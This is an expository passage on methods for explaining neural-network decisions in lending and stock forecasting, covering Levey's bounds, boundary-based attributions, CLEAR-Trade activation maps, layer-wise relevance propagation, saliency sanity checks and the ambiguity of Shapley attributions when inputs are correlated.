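The lender might have decided differently if the two missing inputs had been known. To check, the program calculates the lowest and highest outputs that the missing values could produce. It assumes a range for each missing input, either from the minimum to the maximum in the data or a chosen number of standard deviations around the mean. To find the lowest possible sum at a hidden unit, it uses the bottom of the range if the weight is positive and the top if the weight is negative, and does the reverse for the highest. The unit's curve converts these sums into the lowest and highest activations. Repeating the procedure at the output gives its lower and upper bounds.

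If the lower bound exceeds the threshold, no missing value within its assumed range can reverse an approval. Levey calls such a decision a "conclusion". The sample applicant's approval was a conclusion despite its low Decisiveness.

Levey then repeated the calculation with only the eight inputs that came from the credit report. The network still leaned towards approval, with a Decisiveness of 10.1%, but the decision was now tentative. For a tentative approval, the program reports a second percentage:

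Certainty = 100% × (lower bound − L) / (T − L)

Here it was 47.4%. Levey describes Certainty as how likely the decision is to stay the same given further information. But the formula measures how close the worst case comes to the threshold and doesn't account for how rare that case is, so the result isn't a probability.

The program also suggests which missing input to ask for next. It tries a high and a low value for each one and averages the sizes of the resulting contributions. For this applicant, the number of bank cards (100.0) and time in the present job (96.5) had the most potential influence, and time at the current address (31.7) had the least.

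"Conclusion Explanation" applies the bounds to the known inputs. It treats each one as unknown in turn and records how far the lower bound falls:

Contribution of input i = lower bound − lower bound with input i unknown

For a refusal, it records how far the upper bound rises. These contributions are never negative, because learning an input's value can only narrow the bounds or leave them unchanged.

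The program uses the same scores to look for a set of inputs that is enough to support the conclusion. Starting with the lowest score, it marks inputs as unknown one at a time until the conclusion fails. It then restores the last input and reports all the inputs that remain. For the sample applicant, it could drop only the time in the credit file, so the set contained ten of the eleven known inputs. Levey calls such a set minimal, but a smaller one may exist because the search stops at the first failure without trying the inputs with higher scores.

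A slower search looks for general rules by trying low, medium and high values of every input, and it does check that no value in a rule is superfluous. One of its rules approves anyone with these six values:

- a low number of new accounts
- a low number of accounts now overdue
- a low percentage of accounts ever 60 days overdue
- a medium number of active accounts
- a high number of bank cards
- a long time in the present job

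Levey writes that such an applicant can be assured of approval whatever the other seven inputs are, but this holds only if those inputs stay within their assumed ranges.

A sufficient set can explain a decision that sensitivities cannot. The example network, for instance, predicts no rise at a return of 2 and a volume of 1. At that return, the output never exceeds 0.04 for any volume between −2 and 2, far below the threshold of 1. The return alone is therefore sufficient for the prediction within that range, and Levey's search finds this.

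The bounds include every possible output, but they can be much too wide because the program calculates each hidden unit's range separately. Suppose volume is 0.4 and the return is missing, with an assumed range of −2 to 2. No return in that range can raise the output above 0.76, so the network predicts no rise for all of them. But the program combines the highest possible h1, which requires a return of 2, with the lowest possible h2, which requires a return of −2. The resulting upper bound is almost 2, which is too high to show that the prediction is certain.

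Wide bounds can also change the ranking of inputs. When a = 0 and b = 1, and each input can range from −2 to 2, Conclusion Explanation scores the return at 100 and volume at 98. With exact bounds, volume would score 100 and the return 44. Adam and Likas (2023), in *A Set Membership Approach to Discovering Feature Relevance*, use a later relative of Levey's bounds to explain the decisions of neural classifiers. Their method relies on interval analysis, the mathematics of computing with ranges, and they say that an important problem in that field is keeping the computed range as narrow as possible.

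### One applicant, two rankings

Levey's two explanations rank the sample applicant's inputs quite differently:

| Input | Applicant's value | Decision Explanation | Conclusion Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| New accounts in the last 18 months | 0 | 100.0 | 65.6 |
| Accounts now 30 days overdue | 0 | 49.8 | 100.0 |
| Percentage of accounts ever 60 days overdue | 0 | 34.9 | 44.7 |
| Accounts ever 90 days overdue | 0 | 24.0 | 25.8 |
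| Bank cards | 1 | 18.8 | 78.0 |
| Months at current address | 276 | 13.6 | 20.9 |
| Derogatory public records | 0 | 5.3 | 33.1 |
| Age | 40 | 5.1 | 17.7 |
| Active accounts | 1 | −1.2 | 54.2 |
| Credit inquiries in the last 6 months | 2 | −6.7 | 96.3 |
| Months in credit file | 25 | −49.7 | 3.3 |

Decision Explanation ranks new accounts first. Conclusion Explanation ranks currently overdue accounts first and credit inquiries a close second, although inquiries counted slightly against the applicant in Decision Explanation's ranking.

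Both lists can be right, because each method compares the applicant with a different baseline. Decision Explanation compares the applicant with someone who has an average value for the input. Two inquiries were slightly worse than average, so the score is slightly negative. Conclusion Explanation compares the applicant's value with the worst value the lender would have to allow for if it did not know the input. The network presumably counts many inquiries against an applicant, so knowing that there were only two was very useful. Levey likewise says that the two rankings are only indirectly related, since each measures a different property.

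The disagreement also occurs without hidden units. Under the earlier linear score, income minus twice debt, an applicant with an income of 1 and a debt of 0, which is average, scores 1. Compared with the average, income contributes 1 and debt contributes nothing. But if each input can range from −2 to 2, an unknown income could lower the score by up to 3 and an unknown debt by up to 4. Debt therefore comes first in a Conclusion Explanation and last in a Decision Explanation.

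Either list could easily mislead a reader who sees it alone. From the Conclusion Explanation, the applicant might think that two inquiries were a strength and that one or two more would do no harm. That list also gives the short credit history a small positive score, although the short history counted most against the applicant. A loan officer who sees only the Decision Explanation might not check the number of inquiries, because that list doesn't show that inquiries could have overturned the approval.

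Both lists would seem reasonable to most lenders, so lenders cannot choose between them on plausibility alone. The rescaling also gives the top input a score of 100 whether it moved the output a long way or hardly at all, so the scores are not comparable between applicants or between the two columns. The patent works through a single applicant and does not test whether lenders or applicants understand the difference.

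### Finding the boundary from sensitivities

Levey's Decisiveness measures distance in the output but does not show where the boundary lies among the inputs. Engelbrecht's *Sensitivity Analysis of Multilayer Neural Networks* (1999) locates it using sensitivities, which measure how much the output changes when an input changes slightly. His networks pass their output through a final S-shaped curve, which is steepest at the halfway point, where the decision switches. Cases with unusually high sensitivities should therefore lie close to the boundary.

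For each input, Engelbrecht plotted the output's sensitivity to that input in every training case against the input's value in that case. A sharp peak marks a boundary at a fixed value, such as an income below which the network always refuses. A wide band of similarly high sensitivities marks a slanted boundary, whose position also depends on another input. He then made the same plots for the activation of each hidden unit. These show where each unit is on the steep part of its curve, and so which boundary it helps to form.

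Engelbrecht tried this on invented data with two inputs and three boundaries. Two boundaries were where the first input equals 0.3 and 0.7, and the third was slanted. The plots for a network with four hidden units showed peaks at about 0.3 and 0.7 and a band for the slanted boundary. Three of the hidden units each formed one boundary. The fourth had sensitivities of about zero everywhere, so he concluded that he could remove it. In another test, where the second input was irrelevant, no boundary appeared for that input.

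The method did well on these tests, which had known answers, but none of them used financial data. The plots also describe the network at its current stage of training, which may not match the problem. In a third test, the true boundary was a circle, so both inputs mattered equally. After 50 rounds of training, the plots showed boundaries for only one of the inputs. Boundaries for the other had appeared by 500 rounds. Anyone who took the earlier plots as a description of the data would have dismissed an important input.

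The method also depends on a final curve applied to the output, which the example network lacks. At an average return, that network's output changes fastest with volume at b = 0, but the boundary is at b = 0.55. Adding a final step, tanh(5(output − 1)), and moving the threshold to 0 leaves every decision unchanged but shifts the steepest point to about 0.54, so Engelbrecht's plots would then show the boundary.

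The example network's boundary has two arms that rise from a low point at a = 0, b = 0.55. The right arm soon runs close to the line b = 2a, where h2 changes sign and is steepest. The left arm runs close to b = −2a, where h1 does the same. In Engelbrecht's terms, h2 forms the right arm and h1 forms the left.

### The shortest way to a different decision

On the day when a = 0 and b = 1, the example network's forecast of a rise flips if volume falls by 0.45 or if the return moves by 0.48 in either direction. By this measure, the two inputs matter almost equally, but the sensitivity to the return and the Decision Explanation for the return are both 0.

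Two forecasts with the same Decisiveness can be at different distances from the boundary. If we take 2 as the example network's highest possible output, the Decisiveness of this forecast is 52%. It is also 52% on a day when a = 1 and b = 2.58. But the shortest distance to the boundary is 0.40 on the first day and 0.26 on the second, so a smaller change in the market would reverse the second forecast.

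The shortest route from a = 0 and b = 1 changes both inputs at once. It leads to a boundary point at about a = 0.32 and b = 0.75, or to its mirror image at a = −0.32. Zhuang, Dvornek and colleagues (2019), in *Decision Explanation and Feature Importance for Invertible Networks*, turn such a route into an attribution. If x is the case and p is its nearest boundary point, the explanation is the difference x − p, and the importance of each input is:

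Importance of input i = |sensitivity to input i at p × (xᵢ − pᵢ)|

At the right-hand boundary point, the sensitivities are −1.52 for the return and 1.21 for volume. Multiplying them by the differences of −0.32 and 0.25 gives an importance of about 0.48 for the return and 0.30 for volume, or 61% and 39% of the total. The shortest line to a smooth boundary meets it at a right angle, so the sensitivities at p are proportional to the differences. Each input's share is therefore its squared difference divided by the squared distance.

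The two scores add up to 0.78, although the output is only 0.52 above the threshold, because the formula treats the network as linear between p and x. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, avoid this by averaging the sensitivity along the whole line from p to x:

Attribution of input i = (xᵢ − pᵢ) × average sensitivity to input i between p and x

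This is integrated gradients with the nearest boundary point as its baseline. The attributions now add up exactly to the difference between the output and the threshold. In the example network, each input gets an attribution of 0.26.

Wang and colleagues also propose a simpler attribution, the list of sensitivities at p. They prove that if sensitivities change by at most λ per unit of distance, this list differs from the sensitivities at x by at most λ times the distance from x to p. The sensitivities at x are therefore a good substitute when sensitivities change slowly. In the example network they change quickly, and the sensitivity to the return goes from 0 to −1.52 over a distance of 0.40.

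Wang and colleagues tested both attributions on 1,500 photographs, measuring how much of each fell inside a box drawn around the object. For an ordinary network, the simpler version placed 47% there, the same as ordinary sensitivities. Averaging along the line from the boundary placed 54% there, compared with 50% for integrated gradients with a standard baseline. They conclude that a single piece of the boundary may not be enough to explain a decision. But the box marks what a person would look at, so the test measures how plausible an explanation seems to people. If a network recognised a boat by the water around it, a faithful explanation would score low.

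### Which boundary point is nearest?

Like a sensitivity, the nearest boundary point depends on the units of the inputs. The figures above count one standard deviation of return as equal to one standard deviation of volume. Nothing in the network requires this, and the answer changes considerably with the unit of volume:

| One unit of volume | Nearest boundary point | Return's share | Volume's share |
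|---|---|---|---|
| Half a standard deviation | a = ±0.44, b = 0.93 | 91% | 9% |
| One standard deviation | a = ±0.32, b = 0.75 | 61% | 39% |
| Two standard deviations | a = 0, b = 0.55 | 0% | 100% |

The shares come from the formula of Zhuang and colleagues, and the network computes the same function in every row. An analyst could cause such a change by accident. A few days of extremely heavy trading in the data might double the standard deviation of volume, and the explanation of an ordinary day would then be based on volume alone instead of mostly on the return.

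Zhuang and colleagues measure distance between activations rather than inputs, because the nearest point on a curved boundary is hard to find. They use networks whose inputs can be recovered exactly from their activations. The last step of such a network is linear, so the boundary is flat in terms of the activations. They find the nearest point on it with a simple formula and convert that point back into an input.

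The method correctly identified the three informative inputs out of ten in simulated data. The example network is also invertible, because h1 and h2 together determine a and b. Its activations at a = 0 and b = 1 are 0.76 and −0.76, and the nearest pair on the boundary is 0.5 and −0.5. That pair corresponds to the inputs a = 0 and b = 0.55. Since a does not change, the return gets an importance of zero. The same formula gave the return 61% when distance was measured between inputs in standard deviations.

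Even finding the nearest boundary point is hard for a large network without this property. Wang and colleagues note that the exact search is NP-hard for networks made of linear pieces, so no known method is fast in every case. They ran several programs that look for small input changes able to fool a network, and kept the closest point found within a time limit. Another search might find a closer point and give a different explanation.

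Even an exact search can give an incomplete or unstable explanation when boundary points are tied for nearest. The example network has two nearest boundary points, one on each arm. The right-hand point suggests that the stock did not rise too much, and the left-hand point that it did not fall too much. Both are true, but a program that reports only one point gives only one of these explanations. If the return moves from −0.01 to 0.01, the nearest point switches from the left arm to the right, and the sensitivity to the return changes sign, although the output hardly changes. Reporting both points would solve the problem here, but a network with many inputs may have many boundary points at nearly the same distance.

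The nearest point may also describe a case that cannot exist. For a loan applicant, it might include a third of an overdue account. For a stock, it might be a day whose lowest price was above its highest. An explanation based on such a point can still be faithful to the network, which computes an output for any numbers, even though no real applicant could match it.

Levey's method has the same weakness. The sample applicant had no accounts that had ever been 60 days overdue, so none could ever have been 90 days overdue. Yet Decision Explanation gives the 90-day input a score of 24.0 and Conclusion Explanation gives it 25.8, because both methods include the impossible case of an applicant who has been 90 days late without ever having been 60 days late. The program also includes the 90-day input in its minimal set. The scores are true to the model, because the network does respond to that input,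 but a lender who used the list to decide what to find out would ask an unnecessary question.

A search could be restricted to realistic cases, but someone would first have to decide which inputs can change and which must change together. Because the network's weights do not contain that information, it has to come from the data or from knowledge of lending, and the explanation would no longer describe the model alone.

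## What did activation maps show about stock-market predictions?

The methods so far mostly change the inputs and watch the output, whereas activation maps start from the activations near the end of a network, trace them back to the inputs and colour each input by its importance. Researchers developed these maps for photographs. In *Opening the Black Box of Financial AI with CLEAR-Trade*, Kumar, Taylor and Wong (2017) adapted one to stock-market forecasts. They argued that strict regulation kept the finance industry from using networks that nobody could explain, and they hoped that coloured price charts would remove this obstacle.

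### From activations to colours

The CLEAR-Trade network takes the S&P 500 index's opening, closing, highest and lowest values and trading volume for each of the last 30 trading days, and predicts whether the index will rise or fall on the next trading day. It is a convolutional network, which means that small sets of weights, called kernels, slide along the series. At each position, a kernel produces an activation from only a few neighbouring days. The last layer has one kernel for "rise" and one for "fall". The network averages each kernel's activations over all positions and converts the two averages into probabilities.

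To make a map, CLEAR-Trade sends the last layer's activations back through the weights. For a single layer, the formula is:

Projected response = Σₖ zₖ * wₖ

Here zₖ is the list of activations from kernel k, wₖ is the list of the kernel's weights, and * is convolution. Convolution spreads each activation over the days in its window in proportion to the weights. Suppose the "rise" kernel covers three days with weights of 0.5, 1 and 2, and its activation for days 28, 29 and 30 is 1. Those days then get responses of 0.5, 1 and 2.

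For a network with several layers, the method repeats this step from the last layer l down to the first, separately for each state s ("rise" or "fall"):

R(x|s) = H₁P′₁H₂P′₂ … Hₗ₋₁P′ₗ₋₁Hₗˢzₗ

The formula runs from right to left. It starts with the last layer's activations, zₗ. Hₗˢ projects back only the activations that belong to state s, and each remaining H projects the result through one earlier layer. Each P′ reverses a pooling step, in which the network condensed several neighbouring activations into one. R(x|s) is the final response for state s at position x in the input, such as the volume on day 12.

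At each position, the stronger of the two responses sets the colour, and its size sets the brightness:

Ŝ(x) = the state s with the largest R(x|s)

D(x) = R(x|Ŝ(x))

Green stands for a rise and red for a fall. This choice discards the weaker response, which can matter a good deal, as some invented numbers show:

| Day | Response for "rise" | Response for "fall" | Colour | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
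| 28 | 0.10 | 0.60 | Red | 0.60 |
| 29 | 0.50 | 0.45 | Green | 0.50 |
| 30 | 0.50 | 0.45 | Green | 0.50 |

Two of the three days are green, but the responses for "fall" add up to 1.50 and those for "rise" to only 1.10. An analyst who saw only the colours could not tell that both green days were close to a tie.

A more basic weakness is that the projection uses the weights but not the input values. In the three-day example, the activation of 1 could have come from inputs of 2, 0 and 0, since 0.5 × 2 = 1. Day 28 would then have produced the whole activation, but day 30 would still be brightest on the map and day 28 faintest. The map is closer to a measure of sensitivity, because a small change on day 30 would have the largest effect on the activation.

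Like Yoon's measure, the formula skips the step across each hidden unit. For the example network, it always gives the return a response of 0 and volume a response of twice the output. These are the path sums in Yoon's formula multiplied by the output. When a = 0.3 and b = 1, volume gets 2.60 and the return gets 0, although the above-average return lowered the output. CLEAR-Trade is less rigid because its last-layer activations have positions in time, so it can highlight different days on different charts.

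### What the S&P 500 maps showed

Kumar and colleagues divided three years of S&P 500 data into 30-day segments. They used 90% of the data to train the network and 10% to evaluate it. The network predicted the direction of the index correctly 61.22% of the time.

When the network was right, the map highlighted mainly the last four days, and only the opening, high and low values. When it was wrong, the map highlighted data from nearly three weeks earlier and also gave volume a strong colour. The colours were fainter for wrong predictions, which the researchers took as a sign of low confidence. They did not report the network's output probabilities, which they could have used to check this.

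They justified these findings as "intuitive", reasoning that recent days should affect the index more than days a couple of weeks back, and that volume generally matters little unless it changes a lot. They did not remove the highlighted days to test whether the forecasts depended on them. They wrote that the pattern of opening, high and low values held for most of the correct predictions, but gave no counts.

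The maps did not highlight the closing price, which is less intuitive because a rise in the index is normally measured from one close to the next. The network may have got much the same information from the high and the low, which tend to move with the close. But the researchers did not discuss the omission, and someone who judges maps by intuition is likely to notice the features that fit and overlook the missing one.

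Later work seems to support the emphasis on recent days. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series* (García-García, Hidalgo and Sandubete, 2025) reports that recent values carry much more weight than distant ones in forecasts of cryptocurrencies and traditional markets. It connects this with the weak form of the efficient market hypothesis, under which today's price already reflects all the information in past prices. But if that hypothesis is true, the last four days of prices are no more useful for predicting tomorrow's return than prices from three weeks ago.

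*A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) describes CLEAR-Trade as explaining the network's predictions effectively and does not call for a test of the maps. Its only objection is that CLEAR-Trade ignores external factors that are not in the input data. This confuses the model with the market, because news that never reached the network cannot have affected its prediction, even if it moved the index.

The original version of the method, for images, had better evidence behind it. Kumar, Wong and Taylor (2017), in *Explaining the Unexplained*, blanked out parts of images of handwritten digits and house numbers and measured how often the network still recognised the digit:

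| Image shown to the network | Handwritten digits | House numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 99.26% | 92.60% |
| Only the regions highlighted for the true digit | 79.89% | 69.12% |
| Everything except those regions | 43.45% | 54.46% |

The highlighted regions clearly contained much of the information the network needed. The researchers did not report results for blanking out other regions of the same size, so it is hard to say how much better the map was than a random choice. Success with digits also may not carry over to a network trained on prices, where the signal is far weaker and people cannot recognize the right answer by sight.

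### Was there any skill to explain?

Kumar and colleagues did not report the size of their test set, but we can estimate it from their accuracy of 61.22%. The smallest test set that gives this figure has 49 cases, with 30 correct, and the next smallest has 98, with 60 correct. Three years contain about 750 trading days, and 10% of that is only 75, so 49 is the more likely size.

With 30 correct out of 49, the usual 95% confidence interval is:

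0.612 ± 1.96 × √(0.612 × 0.388 / 49) = 0.612 ± 0.136

The network was right on 30 of 49 days, so its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 48% to 75%. Tossing a coin each day would get at least 30 right about 8% of the time. Always predicting a rise would do so about 16% of the time if the index rose on 53% of days. With 98 cases and the same share correct, the range would be 52% to 71%, which would only just exclude the 50% expected from coin-tossing.

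Kumar and colleagues said they were not trying to achieve the best possible accuracy, but their main finding depends on the network having some skill, because it contrasts the maps for right and wrong predictions. A map can be faithful to a network that has no skill, but if the network was guessing, chance alone determined which predictions were right, and any difference between the two groups of maps was also due to chance. Only 19 of the 49 test predictions were wrong, which is a small number from which to conclude that old data and volume lead the network to wrong predictions.

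An analyst could easily test this claim by marking new forecasts whose activation maps highlight trading volume or data from three weeks earlier, then checking whether they are wrong more often than other new forecasts.

### Relevance propagation and Japanese stocks

A year later, in *Deep Factor Model*, Nakagawa, Uchida and Aoshima (2018) explained a network that they had tested over a much longer period. It predicted the next month's return of individual Japanese stocks from characteristics such as profitability and price relative to earnings. They retrained it every month on the previous 60 months of data and made forecasts for 120 months, from April 2006 to March 2016.

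One network had three hidden layers and another had six. Each month, a simulated portfolio bought the fifth of stocks with the highest forecasts and sold the fifth with the lowest. The six-layer network earned 10.31% a year with a Sharpe ratio of 1.50, compared with 8.17% and 1.00 for a linear model. Their average forecast errors were almost the same, at 0.0669 and 0.0679, so the network's advantage came mostly from how it ranked the stocks. The results cover ten years, which gives an investor more reason to care how the network works than a 49-day record would.

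To explain the forecasts, Nakagawa and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), another method from image recognition. It divides the output among the units in the layer below, then divides each unit's share among the units below that, until it reaches the inputs:

Relevance of unit i = Σⱼ (zᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖwₖⱼ) × relevance of unit j

Here zᵢ is the activation of unit i, or its value if it is an input, and wᵢⱼ is the weight from i to a unit j in the layer above. LRP credits each unit for what it sent to the layer above, its activation times the weight. In the earlier three-day example, with inputs of 2, 0 and 0, LRP correctly gives all the relevance to day 28. The shares at every layer add up to the output, while CLEAR-Trade's responses are not guaranteed to.

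LRP does well on the example network too:

| Return a | Volume b | Output | Relevance of return | Relevance of volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.523 | 0 | 1.523 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 1.302 | −0.224 | 1.526 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.005 | −0.527 | 0.532 |

In the second row, the return correctly gets a negative score. In the third, both sensitivities are close to zero, but LRP shows that heavy volume raised the output and the high return cancelled the increase. The scores still don't measure the effect of removing an input. On that third day, setting volume to its average would change the output by only 0.005, whereas setting the return to its average would raise it by 1.52.

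Nakagawa and colleagues applied LRP to the six-layer network's forecasts at the end of February 2016. They added up the relevance of the characteristics within five groups that investors call factors: risk, quality, momentum, value and size. Quality and value together made up more than half of the total, both for the stock with the highest forecast and for the top fifth of stocks. But these two factors contain eight of the 16 characteristics the paper lists, so they would have made up half if every characteristic had counted equally.

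The researchers compared this result with what investors believed about Japan. Value was known to work well there, and a new corporate governance code had drawn attention to return on equity, which is part of the quality factor. But the code took effect in June 2015, so at most nine of the 60 months of training data came after it. Investors may have anticipated the change, but this explanation fits the market of early 2016 better than it fits the training data.

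Nakagawa and colleagues also compared LRP with the correlation between each factor and the forecasts for the top fifth of stocks. Value had the lowest correlation, 0.08, although LRP assigned it large relevance. They concluded that without LRP "we could misinterpret the return factors". The disagreement alone can't show which measure is wrong. Correlation is a poor guide to a nonlinear network, so LRP may well be more accurate, but changing the value inputs and recomputing the forecasts would have tested this more directly.

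*Deep Recurrent Factor Model* (2019) extended the approach to an LSTM, a network that reads a series one step at a time and carries information forward. According to García-García and colleagues, this line of work showed that the importance of factors changes with market conditions, so value might help during a recovery and hurt in a liquidity crisis. The 2018 results cannot show this because they cover a single date.

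### Do the maps depend on the network?

By 2018, researchers working on images had begun to doubt whether some of these maps explained networks at all. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests. The first was to replace a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and check whether its maps changed. The second was to train a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised the labels, then compare its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

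Maps of plain sensitivities changed in both tests, as they should. So did maps from Grad-CAM, which weights the activations of the last convolutional layer by how strongly the output responds to them. Maps from guided backpropagation, which traces sensitivities back through the network but sets negative ones to zero, hardly changed when the network's weights changed. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks outlines in a picture without using a network. Adebayo and colleagues warned that a person who sees a bird's outline highlighted may think the outline is why the network recognised a bird.

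They did not test CLEAR or the deconvolution method it builds on, but Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) analysed deconvolution in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*. In its usual form, deconvolution also sets negative signals to zero as it passes them back through the network. Nie and colleagues proved that, in a network with random weights and many kernels, guided backpropagation approximately reconstructs the input image, whichever class it is supposed to explain. Deconvolution gives only noise in such a network, but it too started to reconstruct the image when they added max-pooling, which keeps the largest of several neighbouring activations.

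The same thing happened in a trained network. Nie and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The sensitivities changed greatly, but the deconvolution map stayed almost the same. Across 10,000 photographs, deconvolution maps for two randomly chosen classes also differed far less than the sensitivity maps for those classes.

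A stock-market map with this fault would mostly be a faint copy of the price chart. It would highlight sharp moves and unusual volume whether the network predicted a rise or a fall, and an analyst would probably find it convincing.

CLEAR-Trade may have the fault, depending on whether its program sets negative signals to zero, the step that Nie and colleagues blame for the reconstruction. The published equations reverse the pooling but omit this step. Without it, positive and negative signals cancel in a random network and leave noise, so CLEAR-Trade's maps should change when the weights do. If the program instead followed the usual form of deconvolution, which includes the step, the criticism applies directly.

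The maps in the original CLEAR paper offer some reassurance, since different digits dominate different parts of the same image, which would be unlikely if every digit's map had the same shape. Kumar and colleagues did not publish a similar comparison of the "rise" and "fall" maps for the S&P 500. The work on images is therefore a good reason to test CLEAR-Trade, but it does not show that its maps are wrong. Adebayo and colleagues' second test would be simple to run. If a network trained on shuffled "rise" and "fall" labels also produced maps that highlighted the last four days, the pattern would have nothing to do with the market.

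It matters which version of LRP is used. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, tested deconvolution, guided backpropagation and LRP on 200 photographs. They found a bug in Adebayo and colleagues' code that had kept guided backpropagation maps the same when the early layers changed, but confirmed that randomising the last layer did not change these maps. Nor did it change the maps from a popular version of LRP that passes back only positive contributions. Each layer in this version multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries, and after several layers the result points in nearly the same direction whatever it started from, so the last layer can change the map's overall strength but not its pattern.

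This is a serious failure for a forecast, because the last layer combines the evidence for a rise and a fall. But the equation in Nakagawa and colleagues' paper is the basic version of LRP, which keeps negative contributions and doesn't have this problem. Sixt and colleagues note that the basic version is the same as multiplying each input by the output's sensitivity to it in networks like Nakagawa's, whose hidden units pass on positive sums and block negative ones. Their result therefore supports the deep factor model's explanations on this point, but it doesn't show whether the story about quality and value is right.

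Other researchers objected to the tests themselves. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task, and that guided backpropagation passes when the images contain several objects and only one determines the label. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, pointed out that a map of random noise gets an excellent score because it is different every time. They also covered parts of images with blurred patches and found that guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP predicted the effect on the output better than plain sensitivities did. They argued that maps survive randomisation partly because the untouched lower layers still respond to the same parts of the image.

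In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) offer an explanation that fits both sets of results. They argue that these methods recover the input information that the network uses, instead of scoring how much each part of the input contributed to the decision. If so, a map of a price chart could correctly pick out the days that the network relied on without showing whether they favoured a rise or a fall, which CLEAR-Trade's colours are supposed to show.

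### What replaced them

Finance now mostly uses explanation methods that work with any type of model. García-García and colleagues call SHAP, the common software for estimating Shapley values, the "gold standard" in economics. SHAP runs a model with different combinations of inputs present and absent, so it needs no access to activations. But CLEAR-Trade's 30 days of five series make 150 separate inputs, which have 2¹⁵⁰ possible combinations, far too many to try.

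Two newer versions of SHAP reduce the number of combinations by grouping inputs. Vector SHAP treats the whole history of one series as a single input. This would leave five inputs and 32 combinations, and would show whether volume mattered. WindowSHAP groups neighbouring days. Six windows of five days would give 64 combinations and show whether the forecast relied on the latest week or on one three weeks earlier. Kumar and colleagues tried to answer both questions by looking at the colours in activation maps.

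Activation maps are still used in work that treats price charts as images. Jiang, Kelly and Xiu (2020), in *(Re-)Imag(in)ing Price Trends*, trained convolutional networks to predict returns and found that patterns learned from US stocks predicted equally well in international markets. This is much better evidence that a network has learned something worth explaining. *Enhancement of price trend trading strategies via image-induced importance weights* (2024) used a deeper network and a smoothed form of Grad-CAM to mark the important parts of each chart, then built trading signals from the marks. Profits from these signals would show that the marks carry information about returns, but not that they accurately reflect how the network makes its predictions.

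## Why can an explanation look convincing and still be wrong?

Kumar and colleagues accepted their stock-market maps because the colours matched their intuition, and Nakagawa and colleagues' account of quality and value fitted what investors already believed about Japan. Explanations like these can be wrong even when the software works as intended, because every method depends on choices that the network does not determine.

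### Inputs that carry the same information

An index's opening, high, low and closing prices differ little within a day compared with how far the index moves over the years. *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (2026) found correlations above 0.99 between all four for the S&P 500, so it kept only the close. A network that receives all four prices can weight them in many ways and still make nearly the same forecasts.

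Two inputs are enough to show the problem. Let H and L be the day's high and low, both standardised, with a correlation of 0.99. On a day when both equal 1, the formulas H, L and 2H − L all forecast 1. Over many days, the second and third formulas typically differ from the first by only 0.14, and by less if the correlation is higher. The two versions of the Shapley value that Chen and colleagues compared divide the credit for these forecasts very differently. The version that ignores correlation gives each input its weight times its distance from the mean, as *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes:

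| Formula | High, ignoring correlation | Low, ignoring correlation | High, using correlation | Low, using correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 1 | 0 | 0.505 | 0.495 |
| L | 0 | 1 | 0.495 | 0.505 |
| 2H − L | 2 | −1 | 0.515 | 0.485 |

The last two columns assume that the inputs are linearly related. For the formula H, learning the low before the high raises the expected forecast by 0.99, while learning it after the high adds nothing, so the low's average contribution is 0.495.

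The version that ignores correlation is faithful to each formula, but an analyst normally sees only one formula. The first would suggest that buyers are chasing new highs, and the second that they step in when prices dip. Both stories sound reasonable, and the price history gives hardly any basis for choosing between them. The version that uses correlation gives nearly the same answer for all three formulas, but it credits the low with almost half of a forecast that doesn't use it. Only the total for the pair is the same throughout the table. Chen and colleagues showed the same splitting in a formula with weights of 1, 2 and 3, and found that the estimates took longer to settle as the correlation rose.

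*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that a ranking of inputs cannot always be faithful to the model, stable when someone retrains the model, and complete, meaning that it puts every pair of inputs in order. Suppose two equally good models rank income and the debt-to-income ratio in opposite orders. A faithful ranking must agree with each model, and a stable one must be the same for both, so a complete ranking would have to put income both above and below the debt-to-income ratio. The solution is to average over many retrained models and report a tie.

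The theorem applies only if such a pair of models exists, and correlation alone does not guarantee that. Caraker and colleagues write that income and the debt ratio can swap places in about half of all retrainings, but in their simulated credit data the two swapped only 8% of the time, despite a correlation of 0.99. The inputs also have to be about equally important. In real loans from LendingClub, age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age contributed three times as much and the order was stable. When correlated inputs are about equally important, the effect can be large. In a simulation with five correlated kinds of income, 43.2% of refused applicants got different top reasons from different retrained models.

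Each of those reasons may still be faithful to its own model, but it is easy to mistake one for a fact about borrowers or markets. Patel (2026), in *Quantifying USA tariffs effect*, trained a tree-based model to predict closing prices and ranked its inputs by average SHAP value, in index points:

| Input | Australia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 303.83 | 272.22 |
| High | 217.19 | 386.29 |
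| Open | 15.34 | 44.01 |

Patel reports that the three prices largely duplicate one another, yet concludes that the daily price range is a "structural driver of price formation". The reversal between the two countries could easily come from how each model happened to divide importance among the overlapping prices. The low score for the opening price does not mean that it carries little information, since it is redundant in a model that already uses the high and the low.

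Patel shuffled one input at a time, measured the loss of accuracy, and offered the results as evidence that the high and low each carry independent information. But a model retrained without one of them would probably do almost as well, as with the two nearly identical interest rates earlier.

### What the baseline leaves open

On the day when a = 0 and b = 1, the example network's output is 1.523. The return contributes 0 to this output if its baseline is the mean, and 1.518 if its baseline is 2. Both calculations are correct, and nothing in the network makes one baseline better than the other.

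Shapley values remove a different ambiguity, which is the order in which a method replaces the inputs. The formula is:

Shapley value of input i = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

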